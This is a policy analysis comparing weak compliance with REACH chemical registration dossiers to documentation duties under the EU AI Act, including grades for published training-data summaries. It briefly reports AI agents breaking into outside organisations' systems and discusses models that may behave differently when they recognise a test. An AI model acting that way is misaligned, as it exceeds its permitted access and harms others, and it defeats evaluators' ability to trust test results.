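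The new data sometimes matter for safety. CIRS Group reports that after receiving them, ECHA referred more than 15% of cases to national authorities and recommended considering further measures to control the risk. But in 2025 ECHA published three reassessments based on data from compliance checks, and all three concluded that no further regulatory measures were currently necessary.

### What remained deficient in 2026

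In June 2026, ECHA published its report on the operation of REACH from 2021 to 2025. Its announcement, reproduced in SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026), calls the law important for managing chemical safety but lists data quality and the lack of timely updates among the remaining problems. Accounts of the report differ on the scale of these problems. The European Outdoor Group's *ECHA* mentions data that are incomplete "in some cases", while CIRS Group describes substantial non-compliance in many dossiers, a backlog of follow-up work, and a severe lack of toxicity data on nanoforms.

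In a letter to the Commission, two environmental organisations, the EEB and the Health and Environment Alliance (HEAL), quoted two figures: companies had not updated 54% of active registrations since 2021, and had not updated 16% for a decade (EEB and HEAL, 2026). A company with nothing new to add has no duty to update, so an old dossier is not necessarily deficient. Still, it would be surprising if a sixth of registrations had needed no change in ten years, given how many of the dossiers from the early deadlines failed when checked.

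The industry has corrected some dossiers voluntarily. Cefic began a review programme in 2019, the year the action plan called on industry associations to organise one. Since then, lead registrants and companies that registered alone have re-evaluated 5,833 dossiers, according to Cefic. In 2024, 196 companies took part, and they had updated or intended to update about 73% of the dossiers they re-evaluated that year. The changes included new hazard data, better descriptions of the substance and revised risk assessments. For 202 substances, the changes involved the more demanding studies required at high volumes.

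This large effort probably reached many dossiers that ECHA would never have selected. The 73% suggests that most of these dossiers needed work. But Cefic's count includes updates that companies have only promised, and Cefic does not report how many of the revised dossiers would pass a compliance check. Companies that volunteer for such a programme are also unlikely to have the worst files. In 2025 ECHA checked 13 dossiers from companies that had left joint submissions to file on their own, and found almost all non-compliant.

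None of these figures gives the share of all dossiers that now comply, because ECHA counts checks, decisions and replies, and picks dossiers where it expects gaps. Only a new survey on the German model, with a random sample and the same endpoints, could measure how much the whole database has improved.

### The abandoned revision of REACH

The Commission announced a revision of REACH in October 2020. One aim was to improve the compliance of registration dossiers, according to *REACH Regulation* (2026), a Council of the European Union background paper for ministers. The Commission repeatedly postponed the proposal. In September 2025, two Dutch members of parliament, Kostić and Koekkoek, still expected it by the end of that year or early the next (*Report on the EU REACH rapporteurship*, 2025). In April 2026, the Commission dropped its plan to propose the revision during its current mandate.

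The main argument for dropping it is stability. European chemical companies face high energy costs and strong foreign competition, and the Council of the European Union noted that they had repeatedly asked for predictable rules. Reopening the law would mean a long negotiation with an uncertain outcome. Cefic adds that REACH is well designed and that most of its problems come from how authorities implement and enforce it.

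Cefic is partly right about enforcement, because national authorities can already penalise a company that ignores a decision, and the 2019 plan suggested that some might also be using marketing bans. In the model, member states could therefore raise F without new EU law. But the authorities have been trying to improve implementation since 2019, and in 2025 almost a third of the follow-up evaluations still ended in a referral for enforcement. The planned power to revoke registrations would have made the consequences depend less on where a company was based.

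The Commission now intends to adapt REACH through comitology, a procedure in which it adopts technical measures with the approval of a committee of member states. It has also promised stronger enforcement, with an emphasis on products from outside the EU. There is a good case for that emphasis, because inspectors found that one in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration. But stricter import controls will do little to improve poor dossiers, which are a different problem from missing registrations.

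EEB's *Options for improved implementation, enforcement, and modernization of REACH* (2026) calls for three measures that the organisation thinks the authorities can take without a full revision of REACH: a two-year interval for updating registrations, publication of the names of non-compliant companies, and national sanctions equivalent to revocation, such as suspending a company's operations. The fixed interval would address neglected dossiers most directly, since companies could no longer wait for ECHA to find them. But ECHA would receive far more updates than the roughly 14,000 new and updated dossiers it received in 2025, and a company could meet the deadline by resubmitting the same weak argument.

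## Does the same weakness threaten AI documentation?

Some writers on AI policy have looked to REACH for ideas. Dodds (2020), in *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*, tried out chemical registration as an analogy for regulating machine learning. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a proposal for official registers of AI models, lists ECHA's introduction to REACH among its references. Both treat registration as something AI regulators might copy. The deficient dossiers suggest a warning instead, and the argument for it rests on what the two laws have in common:

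1. The company that sells the product writes the file on it.
2. Authorities rarely review a whole file before the sale.
3. A gap in the file costs the company little until somebody finds it.
4. Therefore, many files will be deficient unless checks are frequent or penalties are high.

The argument implies that information will be missing or inadequate, but not that the systems themselves are dangerous. Like the incentive model for REACH, it leaves out honest mistakes.

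Legal scholars criticised self-assessment in the AI Act from the start. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) found almost no situations in which the Commission's first draft required a notified body. They thought these bodies might never be needed, even for biometric systems, because providers could assess themselves once harmonised standards existed. The final Act keeps most of this design.

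### Who sees the file before the sale?

The AI Act involves outsiders even less than REACH does. Under REACH, laboratories must run toxicity tests according to good laboratory practice, a quality system that national inspectors monitor. The Lyon firm can test its recruitment tool itself, and under internal control it also decides whether the results are good enough.

The firm also hands over its technical documentation only when an authority asks for it, so until then nobody checks even whether it is complete. This would make a widespread problem harder to discover. BfR could screen 1,814 dossiers because companies had already submitted them to ECHA. An authority that wanted to do a similar study of recruitment tools would have to demand the file from each provider, and the Act doesn't require it to examine any minimum share of these files.

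Many national authorities may not be ready to ask for AI documentation. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission who their contact point for market surveillance was, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by Gao (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. A country may, however, have a working authority without having reported a contact point.

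Notified bodies make the Act stronger for the systems they assess, but in Annex III these are only biometric systems. For products such as medical devices, the 2026 regulation lets bodies already appointed under the product's own law assess the AI requirements too, if the authorities have checked their independence and competence. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius also had doubts about notified bodies in general, because the provider chooses the body and the bodies often outsource their work, so little is known about what they do.

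The delay to harmonised standards affects providers differently. In 2021 the Commission expected the standards in 2024 or 2025, but in July 2026 the legislators were still citing the lack of standards as a reason to postpone the high-risk rules. A provider of a biometric system can't choose internal control without standards or common specifications to apply, so the delay means more outside assessment for these systems. The Lyon firm can use internal control with or without a standard, but without one it has to work out for itself what the law requires and then judge whether it has complied.

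### What does a gap cost the provider?

IRM UK's *How China made AI governance operational* (2026) explains that an authority that finds technical documentation unavailable must first order the provider to remedy this. It restricts or withdraws the system only if the provider fails to do so. A provider that hasn't finished its file may therefore get a second chance, much like a registrant that ECHA orders to supply a missing study.

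The fines can be much larger than anything in the REACH procedure. Under Article 99 of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a provider that breaks its obligations for high-risk systems can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two, and the 2026 regulation extends this lower limit to small mid-caps.

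The difference matters a good deal in the incentive model used above for REACH. Suppose the Lyon firm has a turnover of €8 million, a proper bias test would cost it €100,000, and its maximum fine is €240,000. Skipping the test is cheaper unless the chance of a check is at least C/(C + F), which is 29%. A company with a turnover of €10 billion faces a maximum fine of €300 million, so even if its test costs €1 million, a chance of about one in 300 is enough to deter it from skipping the test. Both thresholds rise if authorities fine less than the maximum.

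The threat of withdrawal could deter the small firm much more effectively. If an order took the tool off the market for three months and cost the firm €2 million in sales, the chance of a check needed to deter the firm would fall from 29% to about 4%. ECHA cannot order withdrawal after a compliance check. An authority with that power might not use it for an inadequate file when nobody has shown that the tool causes harm.

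The premise that providers risk little by leaving gaps in their documentation is doubtful for the largest providers, who face high fines and a lot of public attention. It is more plausible for the many smaller companies that will sell high-risk systems.

### The first documents under the AI Act

Nobody can calculate a compliance rate for high-risk files until the rules apply. The closest evidence is the summary of training content that the law requires providers of general-purpose models to write and publish, using a template from the AI Office.

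The duty to publish a summary of training content has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers until a year later. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) first looked for summaries from six leading providers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI. In January 2026 they found none from these six, but they did find four from smaller organisations and a Microsoft document that resembled the template without mentioning the duty.

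AI Accountability Lab, the research group behind the study, counted 39 summaries on 7 August 2026, five days after fines became possible (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By early December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* listed 80, including at least one from each of the six companies. Some of the increase will be due to new models and the group's continued searching. But the researchers had found no summaries from the six companies while there was no penalty, as one would expect from the REACH argument.

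The group also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary and had none. Maynard, in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal*, attributes missing summaries mainly to the later deadline for older models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that providers have until August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025. The group had excluded these models from the August count, so the later deadline can't explain the 20 summaries missing there, although the group calls its analysis preliminary.

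#### How good are the summaries?

The researchers grade a summary by asking up to 242 questions about it, such as whether it names the provider and whether it describes the data sources clearly. They score each answer as sufficient, partly sufficient or insufficient, give important questions more weight, and convert the averages into letter grades for transparency and usefulness.

By December they had graded 64 summaries. On transparency, 46 were in the C range and only six in the A range. On usefulness, 27 got a D+ or worse. No summary from the six leading providers got more than a C+ on either measure. The Swiss AI Initiative, a much smaller developer, got an A and an A+ for its Apertus models. So developers can write good summaries, though this is probably easier for one that has decided to be open about its data.

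In August the group found that most providers named Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version. The archive changes over time, so a reader can't tell which pages a company used. No provider listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains. Some wording was too vague to check, such as Microsoft's statement that it "may use" a method to filter out illegal content.

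A company could lose marks in this grading without breaking the law, because the researchers deliberately counted optional fields as mandatory to reward providers who gave more information. A second researcher checked each of the first five assessments but did not score the summaries independently.

Unlike the technical documentation of a high-risk system, a summary is also short and public, and a company facing copyright claims has reasons to keep it vague. Those reasons are weaker for technical documentation, which is confidential and could therefore be more complete. But nobody outside the company would see bad documentation unless an authority asked for it.

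The official check of the summaries may be shallow. According to *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* (Scannell, Moore and Keaveny, 2025), the AI Office verifies that a provider has filled in the template, but not which works the provider used. This is similar to ECHA's completeness check.

### Other evidence on AI providers

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models. Scores averaged 40.69 and ranged from 14 to 95. The 2024 average was 58, but the indicators and the companies had changed since then, so the drop doesn't show that disclosure fell by that much. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used the models after release. They often described their evaluations, but in too little detail for outsiders to repeat them,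 and none adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data.

The index measures voluntary openness, which is a poor guide to legal compliance. IBM scored highest and Writer was in the top three, yet the AI Accountability Lab lists models from both as missing a legally required summary. A low score is equally weak evidence of a bad technical file, since a company may keep thorough records that it doesn't publish.

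The AI Office has also begun to question what providers give it. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, links requests to OpenAI and Anthropic with incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. The AI Office had decided that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were insufficient. This is an official judgement on documents written by providers, but it concerns two companies that the office had a particular reason to investigate so, like ECHA's early targeted checks, it doesn't give a failure rate for providers in general.

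New York City's law on hiring algorithms covers products much closer to the Lyon firm's. Employers who use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias and publish a summary of the results. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city enforced this law. The city's consumer agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The audit is about published notices and summaries, so it offers little evidence about technical files, but it shows that a low number of reported violations can result from weak checking.

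### Where the comparison breaks

REACH's annexes name the studies a company needs, so the German assessors could use decision trees to check, for example, whether a dossier included a 90-day study. The AI Act, by contrast, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and until there are standards, the provider largely decides what level is appropriate. Two recruitment firms could measure bias in different ways and reach opposite conclusions about the same tool, without either making a mistake.

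This makes it harder to identify clear failures. A survey of AI files modelled on the German one might find a smaller share deficient than the 58% in the first REACH screening, because there would be fewer definite requirements to miss. Blankvoort and colleagues had this difficulty with the training summaries, where the template allows long free-text answers that they found hard to score consistently.

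Two other differences favour AI documentation. Chemical companies have to avoid animal tests where they can, but a recruitment firm has no comparable reason to avoid testing its tool. Software tests are also much easier to repeat. ECHA would need months and a large number of rats to repeat a 90-day study, but an authority with access to the recruitment tool could run a few thousand applications through it and compare the results with the firm's. The authority would still need suitable test data and staff who know how to use them.

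#### A test on the wrong version

Unlike a registered chemical, an AI system may change after its provider documents it. If the provider documents an evaluation of one version and sells another, it repeats the chemical companies' mistake of testing the wrong material.

Suppose the Lyon firm tests its tool in March. In May the supplier of the underlying model replaces it with a new version, and in June the firm starts selling the tool with the March results in its file. The test report is genuine, signed and dated, but it describes a different system from the one on sale. The change may make no difference, just as a small impurity in a solvent may be harmless. The firm can't know whether it matters without a new test or a good argument that the old results still apply, the equivalent of read-across.

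The training summaries already show that it can be unclear what counts as a single model. The AI Accountability Lab criticised Google for covering whole families of models in one document despite significant differences between them. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for some models in the same family, and these often showed important technical and legal differences. OpenAI had published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but none for GPT-5.6 Sol, and the lab could not tell whether the law required a second one.

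The AI Act has some protection against this. Annex IV requires the provider to state the version of the system and how it relates to earlier ones, so an authority could notice the mismatch. Under the 2026 regulation, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must also agree in writing to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply. But the provider still has to repeat the tests and update the file. REACH registrants often went years without updating their dossiers, even though their products changed much less.

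#### Models that recognise a test

A solvent has the same effect on a rat whether or not the solvent is being tested, but an AI model that detects a test could behave differently than it would in ordinary use. During evaluations, some models have produced outputs that expressed suspicion of being tested.

A model can identify a likely test without changing its behaviour, so identifying one doesn't prove that the results are wrong. But if the model does behave differently when tested, a provider could run the right test on the right version, report it honestly and still have a misleading file. Reading the documentation more carefully would not reveal the problem. This matters most for advanced general-purpose models and systems built on them, and hardly at all for a simple program that scores CVs.

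### The case against stricter checking

Critics thought the documentation duties excessive even in the first draft. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) calls the high-risk requirements disproportionate and compares them to those for running nuclear power plants or developing aircraft. It also argues that using the proposed powers of access to data and documentation would cost hundreds of billions of euros and require practically all of the EU's AI expertise. That estimate assumes an enormous programme of checking. ECHA made 214 compliance checks in 2025, and an authority examining a similar number of AI files would need far less. The concern about expertise is more serious, because authorities would have to compete with AI companies for people who can judge an evaluation.

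Self-assessment also has a reasonable basis. Much of the AI Act's wording comes from a 2008 framework for EU product law, under which manufacturers of many products already assess their own compliance. The provider usually knows its system best. Requiring outside review of every file before sale would delay even careful providers, and small firms would find the cost hardest to bear.

The strongest objection is probably that compliance checks are slow. ECHA has 12 months from the start of a check just to prepare a draft decision. If an AI authority took that long to check the recruitment tool, the firm might replace the underlying model before the authority finished. This is a good argument against copying ECHA's procedure, but it applies less to quick checks of whether a file exists, describes the current version and contains the tests it lists.

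Stricter checks could also lead providers to avoid the high-risk category. If authorities examined only the files of systems that providers classified as high-risk, a firm with a borderline product would have one more reason to claim the exemption in Article 6(3).
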